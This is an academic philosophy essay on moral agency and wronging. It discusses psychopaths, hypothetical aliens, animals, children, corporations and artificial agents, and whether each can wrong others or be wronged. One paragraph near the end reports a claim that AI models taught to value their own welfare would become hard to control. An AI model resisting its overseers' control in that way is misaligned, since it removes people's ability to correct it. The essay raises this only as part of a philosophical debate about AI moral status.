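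Talbert accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument but disputes the claim about kindness. He suspects that the beer and car chases in the example prejudice us, and asks us to imagine instead a psychopath who loves poetry, opera and good wine, and loves giving them to other people. We would want more than this from someone close to us, but from a stranger it might be almost all we ask. If someone does you a favour and says "It was my pleasure", you don't stop feeling grateful because you believe him. Talbert concludes that this psychopath is kind, or close enough to kind for something like gratitude to be appropriate. By the same reasoning, the harmful psychopath is cruel, or close enough to cruel for something like resentment to be appropriate.

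The symmetry is also doubtful. Gratitude is a response to good will, so nobody earns it merely by bearing you no malice. Resentment, as Strawson pointed out, can be a response to indifference as well as to ill will. If a stranger steps over you while you are choking, you can resent him without supposing that he wanted you to choke. So a man without concern for others may be incapable of kindness and still give them cause for resentment. Nelkin's stricter notion of indifference would exclude him, but it would also exclude many ordinary wrongdoers.

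Nelkin admits she isn't sure what the cruel counterpart of acting for someone's sake would be. Spite is a good candidate. Someone who blocks a colleague's transfer because she wants it is guided by her interests, but he acts to set them back.

### Whether resentment fits

Talbert's other reply is about resentment. An emotion represents its object in some way, as fear represents something as dangerous, and it is fitting only if that representation is accurate. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson suggest that resentment involves the thought that someone has wronged you, not merely slighted you. Whether we can properly resent a psychopath therefore depends on what this thought includes.

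Resentment may include the thought that the wrongdoer could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did. In that case, the attendant is mistaken if he resents the robber. But resentment may involve only the thought that someone intentionally, and without justification, treated you in a way you did not deserve. The robber treated the attendant that way whether or not he could recognise the moral reasons against it. Talbert thinks this second account of resentment is plausible.

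If it turns out to be wrong, he thinks there would still be a closely related emotion that responds to a rational agent deliberately and unjustifiably setting himself against our interests. Feeling and expressing this emotion would be very much like blaming someone. Ramirez similarly argues that psychopaths are not morally responsible, but that hatred and contempt can still be fitting responses to them because their choices can express hateful or contemptible nonmoral values.

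The fallback may be enough for the attendant, who can go on feeling much as he did. It leaves open whether the robber wronged him, since it allows that resentment, which involves the thought of having been wronged, may be inappropriate. But the related emotion also involves the thought that the robber acted without justification. We do not say this of a wasp, because a wasp needs no justification for stinging anyone. If the robber did need a justification, moral standards already apply to him, and little more is needed to conclude that he owed it to the attendant not to attack him.

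### A lower grade of act

In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2014) argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other people who do the same things, because their acts have less moral content. He defines an act's content as what the agent intends, together with the facts the agent is aware of and considers relevant to the act. He borrows a ranking from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in which an act has the most moral content if the agent responds to moral reasons, less if the agent is aware of them but disregards them, and the least if the agent doesn't register them at all.

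In his first argument, Levy compares the psychopath with an anthropologist who knows the rules of the community she is studying but does not think they bind her. He sets aside her ordinary moral reason not to upset her hosts. He then imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks its rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath neither responds to a genuine moral reason nor ignores one, so his act has little moral content. Levy argues that when the psychopath breaks a genuine moral rule, he again sees himself as breaking a rule that matters only to other people, so this act also has little moral content.

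But the two situations don't look the same to the psychopath. If he stays at home during the hunt, he breaks a rule but hurts nobody, whereas if he hits a man with a piece of wood, he can see the man bleeding. Levy replies that when the psychopath ignores the man's distress, he isn't ignoring it *as* a moral reason. Talbert never claimed that he was, and on Talbert's account it is enough that the psychopath knew about the pain and gave it no weight.

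Levy's second argument is that many psychopaths cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. He thinks that harming people is especially serious because it interrupts their plans and projects. To understand this, an agent needs what psychologists call mental time travel, the ability to relive past episodes and imagine future ones from the inside. Levy cites evidence that many psychopaths are bad at it. One prisoner told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of these jobs. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy concludes that such psychopaths intend, at most, the kind of harm that we intend when we harm an animal.

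This argument applies to fewer people than the first, as Levy recognises, because some psychopaths pursue careers and carry out long-term plans. It may not apply even to some of the people he discusses. He mentions a man who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women and thought they had got their money's worth. Such a swindler usually has to know what his victims hope for and fear, which requires some grasp that they have lives to plan.

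Even if both arguments succeed, they only concern how much blame a psychopath deserves. Levy thinks a psychopath may deserve none in some cases. But an act that resembles harming an animal can still wrong its victim, since most people think we wrong a dog by kicking it.

### The evidence about real psychopaths

Much of the evidence comes from a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel used with children. An experimenter describes a transgression and asks whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three usually say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting would not. Researchers call the first kind of rule conventional and the second moral.

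In 1995, James Blair gave the task to a small sample of incarcerated psychopaths. They tended to say that every transgression would be wrong, even if someone in authority permitted it. If they had regarded all rules as conventions, they should have said that hitting would be fine with permission. They were also less likely than the comparison group to explain a moral wrong by mentioning the victim's welfare. Blair thought they were trying to appear reformed in the hope of early release, but philosophers have noted that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

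Later studies only partly supported Blair. In 2010 Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam studied adolescent offenders with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent antisocial behaviour in young people. Those who scored high for psychopathy could tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, but not reliably by considering whether an authority could permit the act.

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove offenders' incentive to look reformed by giving them a list of transgressions and telling them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules. Total psychopathy scores no longer made any difference to how well the offenders sorted the list. Intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, although those who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did somewhat worse.

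Levy objects that this version was easier, and that participants were asked what most people would consider wrong, which someone could work out by listening to others. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, makes a similar point about the earlier results. Psychopaths often cite "the rules" to explain why something is wrong, but they plainly give the rules no weight when they decide what to do. He infers that they are deferring to other people's moral views when they answer, and that they sometimes get those views wrong.

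Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes a more recent study that measured prisoners' automatic reactions to words such as "murder" instead of relying on what they said. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted negatively in under a second, too fast to control. Those high in psychopathy showed little or no such reaction, though they reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them, and that they are not accountable for their crimes, even though the crimes reflect their character. Automatic reactions are better evidence than verbal answers, which are easy to fake. But a homicide detective might also stop reacting to the word "murder" and still understand why murder is wrong.

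The philosophical argument depends less on the sorting task than its place in the literature suggests. Talbert and Nelkin both stipulate that their psychopath cannot see other people's pain as a reason, and they disagree about what would follow. If real psychopaths do understand morality, they are ordinary wrongdoers with unusually little concern for others, and neither argument is refuted. The task is also a poor measure of the ability in question. Levy points out that pinching someone breaks a moral rule but is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour, and that a boxer can permit someone to hit him.

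Talbert's argument requires the psychopath to know what he is doing to his victim, so other evidence matters more to it. A rapist told Hare that he realised his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it: "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." If he meant this, he failed to understand what terror was like for them, rather than judging that it was no reason to stop. Finlay thinks that this kind of ignorance excuses, but that in other cases psychopaths know the relevant facts and are unmoved by them, and we can then hold them morally responsible. The robber may be such a case, since he presumably knew that being hit with a piece of wood hurts.

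### Agents that are not human

We can stipulate how much an imaginary alien understands, whereas it is hard to tell how much any real psychopath does. Scanlon's position already covers such aliens, because *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) extended moral criticism to "a rational creature who fails to see the force of moral reasons". As Wonderly explains, Scanlon requires that the creature be able to understand that an act will injure others and to judge that this is no reason against it. Shoemaker would deny that such a creature could disrespect us, since it cannot understand the norms it violates. Talbert's reply to Shoemaker, *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths* (2012), defended the opposite view.

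Suppose that aliens need somewhere to land. No member of their species has ever regarded another's suffering as a reason for anything. They have studied human beings thoroughly, and they know that landing on a certain street will crush forty people, who feel pain and want to live. They could land in an empty field nearby, but it is muddy. After discussing the mud, the fuel and the delay, they land on the street.

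People may be inclined to excuse a psychopath like the robber because he has a disorder, but the visitors are healthy members of their species. Kelly's case for applying moral standards to people who cannot respond to them is also weaker for the visitors, because most people can meet those standards but no visitor can.

On Thompson's account, whether someone owes duties depends on what members of their kind typically come to grasp. The robber could therefore owe the attendant a duty because he is human, while the visitors would owe the people on the street nothing. Yet the robber and the visitors may have had the same thoughts about their victims. It is strange that he wronged someone and they did not only because other members of his species grasp what he does not.

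Talbert can treat the robber and the visitors alike if what matters is that an agent weighs reasons and gives someone's pain no importance. But in his 2021 reply to Nelkin, he distinguishes psychopaths from Psychlops partly by their resemblance to us. Psychopaths live in a human social world and get by in it by weighing reasons as humans do, which makes them much less alien than Psychlops. The visitors have no place in that world, so if the resemblance is essential, Talbert's argument applies to the robber but not to them.

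If the resemblance isn't essential, he needs another way to distinguish the visitors from Psychlops, which also acts as though your death did not matter. He could say that Psychlops considers only food, whereas the visitors consider many things and still give no weight to the people they will kill. We can usually infer more from what an agent disregards when it takes many other things into account. But the visitors were never able to give weight to human suffering, so Nelkin could reply that their failure to do so shows nothing about their attitude to the people on the street.

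Other visitors might have a morality that they think doesn't apply to human beings. They keep their promises to one another and punish murder, and they understand what it is to have a claim, but they deny that we have any. If they landed on the street, they would be taking a moral stance towards the people there, one that human beings have often taken towards foreigners.

The visitors with no morality are the harder case, because they don't clearly separate the expression requirement from the claim view. Wallace and Darwall both hold the claim view, but they would say that these visitors cannot wrong anyone, because the visitors have no idea of owing anybody anything. Someone who accepts the expression requirement could say that the visitors do wrong the people they crush, provided that judging a person's pain to be no reason to refrain counts as a moral stance. So the verdict depends more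 on how much moral understanding we think claims and moral statements each require than on which of the two wronging involves.

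## Who can be wronged without being able to wrong others

Suppose the aliens with no morality crash-land, and a farmer tortures the survivors for fun. They feel pain and want to live, so he surely wrongs them, even if nothing they did could have wronged him. Babies and dogs seem to be in the same position. It isn't surprising that the two roles require different abilities, since you have to act to wrong someone but not to be wronged. But on some well-known theories of rights, a victim must also be able to do something, such as give permission or make a demand.

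### Control and interests

The two main theories of what rights do for their holders are the will theory and the interest theory. According to the will theory, a right gives you control over another person's duty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, you have a right to have others leave your computer alone because you can release them from that duty by letting them use it. Someone you made a promise to can release you in the same way. According to the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, so you have a right to your computer because owning it makes you better off.

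The will theory implies that babies, dogs and people in comas have no rights, because they can't release anyone from a duty. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick objected that we don't ordinarily doubt that they have rights, such as a right not to be tortured. He also raised a problem about competent adults, who can't waive their right not to be enslaved, even though it seems to be one of their most important rights.

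Will theorists could reply that torturing a baby is terribly wrong but violates no right of the baby's. If wronging someone means violating their rights, the torturer would then do wrong without wronging the baby, like someone who kills a protected bird. That is very hard to believe. Will theorists could instead agree with Nicolas Cornell, who argues that we can wrong people to whom we owe no directed duty. But they would then need another explanation of what makes the baby a victim, and the obvious one is that torture sets back her interests.

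The interest theory can easily include babies and animals, but having an interest in something doesn't give you a right to it. If your husband buys a winning lottery ticket, you have a strong interest in the lottery paying him, but only he has a right to the money. Raz's definition of a right also applies only to a being that "can have rights", so it doesn't settle which beings can have them.

Gopal Sreenivasan combines the two theories. On his view, a claim gives you as much control over another person's duty as it is in your interests to have. Adults usually benefit from being able to waive their claims, since otherwise they couldn't lend anyone a computer or agree to an operation. But being able to sell yourself into slavery is rarely good for you, so the claim not to be enslaved can come without a power to waive it. A baby would gain nothing from controlling other people's duties, so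 all her claims can come without that power. I think this explains the position of infants better than the will theory does, and it keeps what is attractive about the will theory for adults.

### Infants and the authority to demand

Darwall ties claims to the authority to make demands. He can explain the right not to be enslaved, because you can demand that nobody enslave you even if you can't waive the right. But a baby can't demand anything, and Kong (2015), in *The Space Between Second-Personal Respect and Rational Care*, explains why this is a serious difficulty for Darwall. Darwall thinks that both the person making a demand and the person receiving it must have "second-personal competence", which is roughly the ability to work out what free and equal people could demand of one another and to hold oneself to it, and infants lack this ability.

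Darwall replies that a trustee, such as a parent, can make demands on the baby's behalf. Kong doubts that Darwall is entitled to this reply, because Darwall defines authority and competence partly in terms of each other. If authority depends on competence, the baby has no authority for a trustee to exercise. The reply also seems to depend on the baby's interests. A father who demands that the nursery beat his daughter is not speaking for her, and the natural explanation is that a beating would be bad for her.

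Darwall also thinks that we should care for people who lack this competence, that is, do what is good for them. In one of Kong's examples, a parent can ignore a toddler's preference for sweets over broccoli, but must give the child's preferences some weight of their own once he has grown up. In another, a woman may complain about her husband's dangerous sports but not forbid them, though she could forbid their fifteen-year-old son to take part. These judgments sound right, but a nurse who slaps a confused patient has surely wronged him as well as failed to look after him, and an account of care doesn't explain why.

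Another way to include infants is to change how we look at them. Behdadi writes in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* that we can regard someone as a possible target of complaints, a possible source of them, or both. When we exempt a being from complaints, we tend to stop seeing it as a possible source of them too, and Behdadi thinks this makes us overlook much of what matters to it. One of Behdadi's examples is Charlie Swenson, a nonverbal man with a cognitive disability who sat facing the delegates at a United Nations meeting to draft a convention on the rights of people with disabilities. According to one account, his presence conveyed needs that his mother and allies could not fully represent without him, and it prompted the delegates to revise the draft.

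Behdadi also describes how trainers teach dogs and young children to signal, for example by resting their chin on a surface, that the handler can go on with a haircut or a medical procedure. The handler stops if they don't give the signal. When a being can't signal at all, we can imagine what it would say, as parents might when they ask how their baby will one day feel about a decision they are making now. Behdadi concludes that we have reason to treat every moral patient as making claims, and in that respect as a moral agent.

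This is good advice, but it doesn't show that infants and animals really make claims. We could learn a lot from imagining a dog's complaints even if the dog had none. A baby will probably grow up to have opinions about her childhood, but we have to invent the dog's opinions, presumably based on what we think is good for it. Behdadi also doesn't hold that we should treat every moral patient as a possible target of complaints. A baby could have many claims on us without being able to wrong anyone.

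Other philosophers try to widen the group of beings who owe each other things. Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020) start from Darwall's theory and extend his moral community to all agents who can interact with one another as "you" and "I". Delon (2023) argues that nonhuman animals can be persons by belonging to a community they share with others. This may work for a family dog, but you also seem to wrong a wild fox if you torture it, even though you share no community with it. In the same way, the imperialist in Thompson's example wrongs outsiders who share none of his practices. Thompson's own account can include babies, because human beings typically come to grasp claims, but it seems to leave out both the fox and the dog.

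### Animals that act for moral reasons

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals are moral patients but can do neither right nor wrong, because they can't apply moral principles to their choices. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) challenges this view in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* She begins with a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could get food by operating a device that also gave another monkey a painful electric shock. Most refrained, and one went without food for five days and another for twelve. She argues that many animals can sense the badness of another's suffering by sharing the feeling, and can recognise when somebody causes suffering on purpose. In her view, moral agency is a matter of degree, and some animals have some of it.

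The monkeys may have cared about each other, or they may just have found the other monkey's distress unpleasant to watch. But Mark Rowlands argues in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) that a feeling of distress can itself be a moral reason. One of his examples is a dog in Chile that went into highway traffic and dragged an injured dog to safety. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) reconstructs Rowlands's argument.

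1. An emotion is moral if it is appropriate only when some moral claim is true. Distress at another dog's injury, for example, is appropriate only if the injury is bad.
2. An animal can have such an emotion without being able to think about the moral claim.
3. The emotion can move the animal to act.
4. So some animals can act for moral reasons.

Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects. He doesn't think they are moral agents or responsible for what they do, because they understand very little about what they are doing or how to evaluate it.

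Delon doubts that Rowlands can stop there. He appeals to quality-of-will theories, on which you are responsible for an act if it shows good will, ill will or indifference. On some of these theories, you can show good will without thinking about morality. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck deserves praise because he responds to what makes the act right, which is that Jim is a friend and a person. If that is enough for responsibility, an elephant called Grace may also qualify. Observers saw her try to help the dying matriarch of another family, and she seemed distressed when she couldn't.

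Rowlands must therefore either accept that some animals are responsible for what they do or say that they act for moral reasons only in some weaker sense. Delon is fairly sympathetic to the first option, provided that we only appraise an animal's character, for instance as brave or callous, and don't hold the animal accountable.

The weak point is the comparison with Huck, who knows Jim well and understands what recapture would mean for him. Nomy Arpaly, whose theory Delon uses, says a dog can't respond to moral reasons because it can't keep track of things like friendship or respect for persons. If she is right, an animal that helps another in distress may show concern, but its help doesn't show that it sees the other as having a claim to help.

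Most of the literature is about kind animals, but animals that can show good will can presumably also show ill will. Delon mentions orcas that torment baby seals and chimpanzees that brutally kill infant chimpanzees. Talbert thinks a psychopath can show contempt for you by giving your pain no weight, even if he is incapable of giving it any. A chimpanzee that sometimes comforts others seems better able to respond to pain than the psychopath, so it would be odd if only the psychopath could show disregard. Talbert could reply that the psychopath judges that your pain is no reason to stop, while a chimpanzee probably doesn't judge that anything is or isn't a reason. I think this is the best reply, but it depends on facts about chimpanzees that philosophers can't settle by themselves.

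In *Punishing Moral Animals* (2021), Shupe uses a retributive framework, on which wrongdoers deserve punishment, to argue that if some animals are moral agents, some of them deserve punishment in some circumstances, and humans may be best placed to give it. Simoneau-Gilbert more cautiously suggests that we may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible. Asia Ferrin, whom Delon discusses, thinks that animals may be responsible to members of their own species but probably not to us.

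Shupe's conclusion is conditional, and many people will find it so hard to accept that they take it as evidence that animals aren't moral agents. Delon also warns that seeing animals as moral agents could make people treat them worse. He cites Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people grant less moral standing to animals they perceive as harmful. Farmers who already consider wolves a nuisance might come to see them as villains. That would be a good reason to be careful about calling wolves wrongdoers, but it isn't evidence about whether they are.

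### The growing child

A four-year-old promises her neighbour that she will feed his fish while he is away, and forgets. He can hardly complain that she wronged him, since he should never have relied on her. He could if she were fifteen. But children become able to wrong others gradually. In a passage that Delon quotes, Strawson described the treatment of young children as a compromise, "constantly shifting in one direction", between the objective attitude and the attitudes we take towards adults.

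Wrongs can be more or less serious, and wrongdoers more or less to blame, but it doesn't follow that a child can partly wrong someone. If a girl takes her brother's toy, it is hard to say what it would mean for him to have half a complaint against her. The philosopher David DeGrazia suggests a better approach when he remarks that the range of things a being is responsible for depends on which rules it can understand, including roughly what their point is.

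A six-year-old understands why she mustn't hit her brother, so she can wrong him by hitting him. She may also tell a visitor that her parents are getting divorced, without knowing that this was a secret or understanding why anyone would keep it. She has embarrassed her parents but not betrayed them. As she grows up, she becomes able to wrong people in more ways, though each wrong she commits may be complete rather than partial.

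This explains much of the gradual change, but her grasp of any one rule also develops gradually. At some age there may be no definite answer to whether she understands hitting well enough to wrong her brother by it, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. That wouldn't mean she half wrongs him. Hieronymi's account allows more for real degrees. She thinks we rarely resent children, because their assertions carry too little weight, and weight can increase gradually. A teacher may brush off an insult from a six-year-old, mind it somewhat from a twelve-year-old pupil and mind it a good deal from a colleague. This seems true of insults, but less true of the toy, which belongs to the brother however much weight his sister's opinion of him carries.

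What parents say to small children is poor evidence of whether those children can wrong others. Parents tell a two-year-old to say sorry long before she can wrong anyone, because this is how she will learn what an apology is for. Delon points out that this reason for bringing children into our moral practices doesn't apply to dogs, since dogs won't grow up to be moral agents.

Older children, however, can wrong others. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted, tortured and murdered a small boy called James Bulger, having planned to kill a child that day. Rowlands thinks their motives were evil, although they were too young to be responsible. Delon replies that a court convicted them, presumably in part because of their motives, so the case doesn't clearly separate evil motives from responsibility. However much or little we blame the boys, it would be absurd to tell the victim's parents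 that they had harmed their son but not wronged him. So a theory of wronging can't require more understanding than a ten-year-old is likely to have.

### An agent that nothing could wrong

Many philosophers accept that some moral patients are not moral agents, but assume that every moral agent is a moral patient. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that an artificial agent could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had called this combination "utterly unrealistic" because they thought it would require an agent that nothing could affect. You could affect the agent Formosa and colleagues have in mind, for instance by switching it off, but in their view this wouldn't wrong it.

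They begin with a toaster whose warning light protects people only because a designer put it there. They then imagine a system that can analyse complicated situations, identify the moral considerations, weigh them and act on the result in many kinds of new cases. They think such a system, if it were not conscious, might be a moral agent in a limited sense, but argue that it would not be a moral patient. Others hold that agency itself requires consciousness.

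1. A being is a moral patient only if it can consciously register that something has promoted or frustrated its interests.
2. The system is not conscious.
3. So the system is not a moral patient.

The first premise doesn't require a moral patient to feel pleasure or pain. Formosa and colleagues would count a "philosophical Vulcan" as a moral patient. This being, named after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences but is consciously aware when something frustrates its interests. Formosa and colleagues admit that the premise needs more defence than they give it, and that it causes problems for anyone who thinks we have duties to ecosystems.

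They are also unsure whether the system would really deliberate or only appear to, as an actor playing a judge can appear to weigh the evidence without sentencing anyone. If it only appeared to, it might not be an agent, and then there would be no exception to explain.

If a system with no conscious awareness did deliberate, theories of rights would disagree about whether we could wrong it. The interest theory would support Formosa and colleagues' view that we could not, assuming that such a system has no interests of the relevant kind. The will theory gives less reason to think we could not wrong it, since a system might be able to grant and refuse permission without feeling anything. Darwall would have to deny that the system could wrong us without our being able to wrong it, because on his view the competence that allows an agent to answer to our demands also entitles it to make demands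 of us.

Wallace requires wrongdoers to be able to think of themselves as capable of being wronged. A system that correctly understood that nobody could wrong it might therefore be unable to wrong anyone. But suppose that a god whom nothing could harm or offend promised to save your child, and then let her die because it had lost interest. You would have a complaint against the god, even though it could never have one against you. So I think an agent could in principle wrong others even if nobody could wrong it, whether or not an unconscious machine could be such an agent.

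Some companies allow for the possibility that AI systems are moral patients. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, October 2026). The ban applies only in extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, and if moral patients must be conscious, a user who is cruel to an AI system wrongs nobody. The ban could still be worth having for the reason Kant gave for being kind to animals, that cruelty to them can affect how we treat people.

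Suleyman has also called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026). He thinks models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters. That may be a reason to be careful about what we teach them, but it can't show that we owe them nothing, because it would be just as true if they could suffer.

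## Whether a wrongdoer must be conscious

Suppose an airline cancels your flight and lies to you about your right to a refund. You would probably say the airline had wronged you, and you might want an apology from it as well as your money. But you probably don't think the airline feels anything. Its pilots and clerks have experiences, but hardly anyone believes the airline has experiences of its own.

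So either an agent can wrong people without being conscious, or the airline wronged you only in the sense that some conscious people at the airline did. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, thinks this leads to a paradox, because companies can do blameworthy things but lack the capacities that would make them fit targets for angry blame. He argues that no theory that recognises only one kind of responsibility can dissolve the paradox.

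### How a company could have moral views of its own

Hess (2018) argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* that firms can have moral obligations even if they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it feels like to be them. She sets three tests based on Kant's ethics, each harder than the last.

1. The firm can act on principles that everyone could act on, and treat humanity as an end in itself.
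2. It can give itself these principles, treat its own "humanity" as an end, and act out of respect for the moral law.
3. As far as necessary, it can use information and insights that come from empathy.

A firm might meet the first standard by dropping a misleading advert because it could not want every firm to mislead its customers. To meet the second, it would have to drop the advert because misleading people is wrong, not because a regulator was watching. The reference to empathy addresses the worry that an agent without feelings would overlook what matters morally. Although a firm has no feelings, it can learn a lot from employees who have them.

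The earlier article *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (Björnsson and Hess 2017) describes how a firm could come to have principles of its own. Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer, is committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. Its directors are supposed to evaluate new products based on Acme's commitments, not their own preferences. If the two commitments conflict, the board may drop the environmental one even though every director cares about the environment. Employees then carry out the plan, whatever they think of it. Because Acme's commitments respond to evidence, fit together fairly well and guide what it does, Björnsson and Hess treat them as equivalent to beliefs and desires for the purposes of rational action.

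The conditions for responsibility in Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) don't include experience either. Pettit thinks we can hold a group responsible if it faces significant choices, can recognise the relative value of its options and can choose in a way that is sensitive to those values. In his view, businesses, universities and churches routinely meet these conditions. He also thinks that blaming a company as well as its members isn't redundant, since the members may have excuses that the company lacks.

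### Whether a company's statements are only its members'

A company can't write a letter or cancel a flight unless some person does it, so perhaps people at the company make every moral statement that it seems to make. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the disagreement about whether only individuals can be responsible stems from a deeper one about whether facts about individual people can, in principle, explain everything that groups do. If only individuals can be responsible, companies are no evidence that an unconscious agent could wrong anyone.

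Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, defends the opposite view with the example of Atlantis, a fictional online retailer. Atlantis pays its warehouse workers badly and spends the bare minimum on their safety, and many have to leave within a few years with injured backs. Hormio thinks that when they protest, they are challenging a claim implicit in Atlantis's actions, that it is acceptable to treat them this way. This applies Hieronymi's account of resentment to a company. But perhaps no director believes the claim. Each might have been allowed to choose two areas for investment, and too few might have chosen health and safety, though all of them value it.

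Voting can separate a company from its directors even further. Suppose a company's heater sometimes gives people electric shocks. The company's rule is to keep selling the heater only if the fault is rare, the shocks are mild and the warning label is clear. Three directors vote on each point.

| | Is the fault rare? | Are the shocks mild? | Is the label clear? | May we keep selling it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
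| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the rule implies yes |

If the company applies its rule to the majority's answers, it will keep selling the heater, although every director thinks it should stop. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the directors voted on everything at one meeting, they would probably notice the problem, and we could then blame them for not fixing it. If they voted months apart, they might never notice, and nobody at the company would have judged the customers' safety unimportant.

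It isn't clear that the company would have judged this either. A customer who gets a shock has a complaint, but the decision looks more like a careful driver's mistake than contempt. Atlantis is a more convincing case because it has long known what its policy does to people, and it lobbies against laws that would make it treat them better. Some of its managers know this too, but Atlantis has had thousands of managers in its ten years, and a policy like this can outlast any of them.

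Hormio doesn't conclude that Atlantis is a moral agent. In her view, a moral agent must be able to grasp new moral considerations and apply them to new situations, which a company's members can do. She uses "moral actor" for anything that can maintain and express moral positions of its own, and thinks we can hold moral actors fully responsible. If she is right, a company can meet the expression requirement without being a moral agent in the usual sense.

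McKenna, who compared wrongdoing to the opening of a conversation, applied his theory to groups in *Collective responsibility and an agent meaning theory* (2006). According to Björnsson and Hess, he finds it highly doubtful that actual corporations respond to enough kinds of reasons to be morally responsible. Björnsson and Hess reply that a corporation can use human thinking extensively and still have a mind of its own, so to speak.

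That reply would not work for a machine, because even if a company isn't conscious, its members are, and they supply the empathy that Hess thinks a company can use. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that someone could accept that companies are moral agents and still insist that consciousness is required somewhere, so a better test would be an agent with no consciousness anywhere in it.

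### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. It screams when it burns its hand, but feels no pain. Philosophers invented zombies to argue that consciousness must be something beyond the physical world.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether a creature that feels nothing could be a moral agent. A moral zombie gives to charity, insults people, betrays its friends and apologises, just as we do, but it never feels sympathy, guilt or shame. We seem able to imagine such a creature, but Véliz denies that we can coherently imagine it as a moral agent. She thinks the same is true of algorithms, though they resemble us in fewer ways.

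1. A moral agent must be able to understand moral considerations and act on them.
2. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pleasure and pain are like.
3. Algorithms and moral zombies have no experience of pleasure or pain.
4. So algorithms and moral zombies are not moral agents.

Zombies feel nothing by definition. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she can't prove it of rocks either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms feel something.

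The controversial premise is that understanding pain requires having felt it. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot, and she tells it that this hurts and asks it to move. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's shopping, but it does not know how aching arms feel, so Véliz thinks the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot and not a reason.

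Véliz doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like in general. We flinch at the thought of injuring someone, and Véliz follows Hume in thinking that without such feelings, nothing would move us to act morally. A machine that felt nothing would not value anything, even if it had a list of "values" with a number beside each one.

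Parts of her case depend on what algorithms were like in 2021. She wrote that people could program an algorithm but not persuade it with good reasons. That fairly described loan-scoring software, but chatbots now often change their answers when users give them reasons. This doesn't undermine her main argument, because a zombie would change its answers too.

Véliz also cites psychopaths to show that an intelligent agent may be unable to appreciate morality. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, so a lack of sentience can't explain their inability. At most, they show that moral understanding requires emotions such as sympathy and guilt, which is a more demanding condition than the sentience her argument requires.

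Floridi and Sanders had defended the opposite view in 2004, under the name "mind-less morality". As Véliz explains, they hold that an agent is accountable for any action of its own that causes moral good or evil, but is responsible only if it has the right intentions. She objects that identifying something as a moral agent already involves regarding it as responsible. Their account also does little to explain wronging, since a program could cause a great deal of evil without being able to take any stance towards its victims and without owing them anything.

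### Semler's four capacities

Semler calls accounts like Floridi and Sanders's highly revisionary and doesn't rely on them. She tries to show that an unconscious agent could meet the stricter conditions that philosophers usually set for moral agency. She imagines that engineers can give a robot every ability except phenomenal consciousness. The robot can still have what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available to it for reasoning and memory. Semler considers four capacities that the robot would need to be a moral agent.

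A wrongdoer must be able to act, which may seem to require consciousness because people act on what they want, and wanting something seems to be a feeling. Semler replies that many beliefs, desires and intentions involve no feeling. You can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard needn't feel a craving for one. Many philosophers define a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action, and an unconscious robot could have desires in this sense. The teacher example shows that someone can want a marker without feeling the desire, but because the teacher does feel other things, it doesn't show that a creature with no feelings could want one.

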